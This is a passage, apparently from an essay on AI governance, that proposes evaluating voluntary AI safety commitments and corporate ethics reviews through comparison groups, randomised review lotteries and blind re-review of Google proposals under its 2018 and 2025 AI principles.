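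Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign would remove part of the problem. Suppose the share of new models with a published safety test rose from 40 to 70 per cent among signatories, and from 35 to 55 per cent among the others. The signatories improved by 30 points and the others by 20, so at most about 10 points would be due to the commitments. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, which is doubtful if the keenest companies sign first.

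A large company could get better evidence by choosing at random which product teams get an early ethics review with the power to stop a launch. Ethics staff are scarce and a review may now depend on who knows whom, so a lottery would be no less fair. Outside testers who did not know which teams had been reviewed could then examine the finished products. If 30 per cent of products without a review met a safety standard and the review raised this to 50 per cent, the company would need about 93 products in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Teams talk to each other, so some of the benefit would spread to the group without reviews and make the effect look smaller.

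Google could also test fairly cheaply whether its deleted list affected decisions. It could take a few hundred of the many proposals its committees considered between 2018 and 2025, remove the names and dates, and give them to new reviewers. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would use the 2018 principles and the other half the 2025 version. If both groups turned down the same proposals, the list made little difference to such decisions while it was in force.
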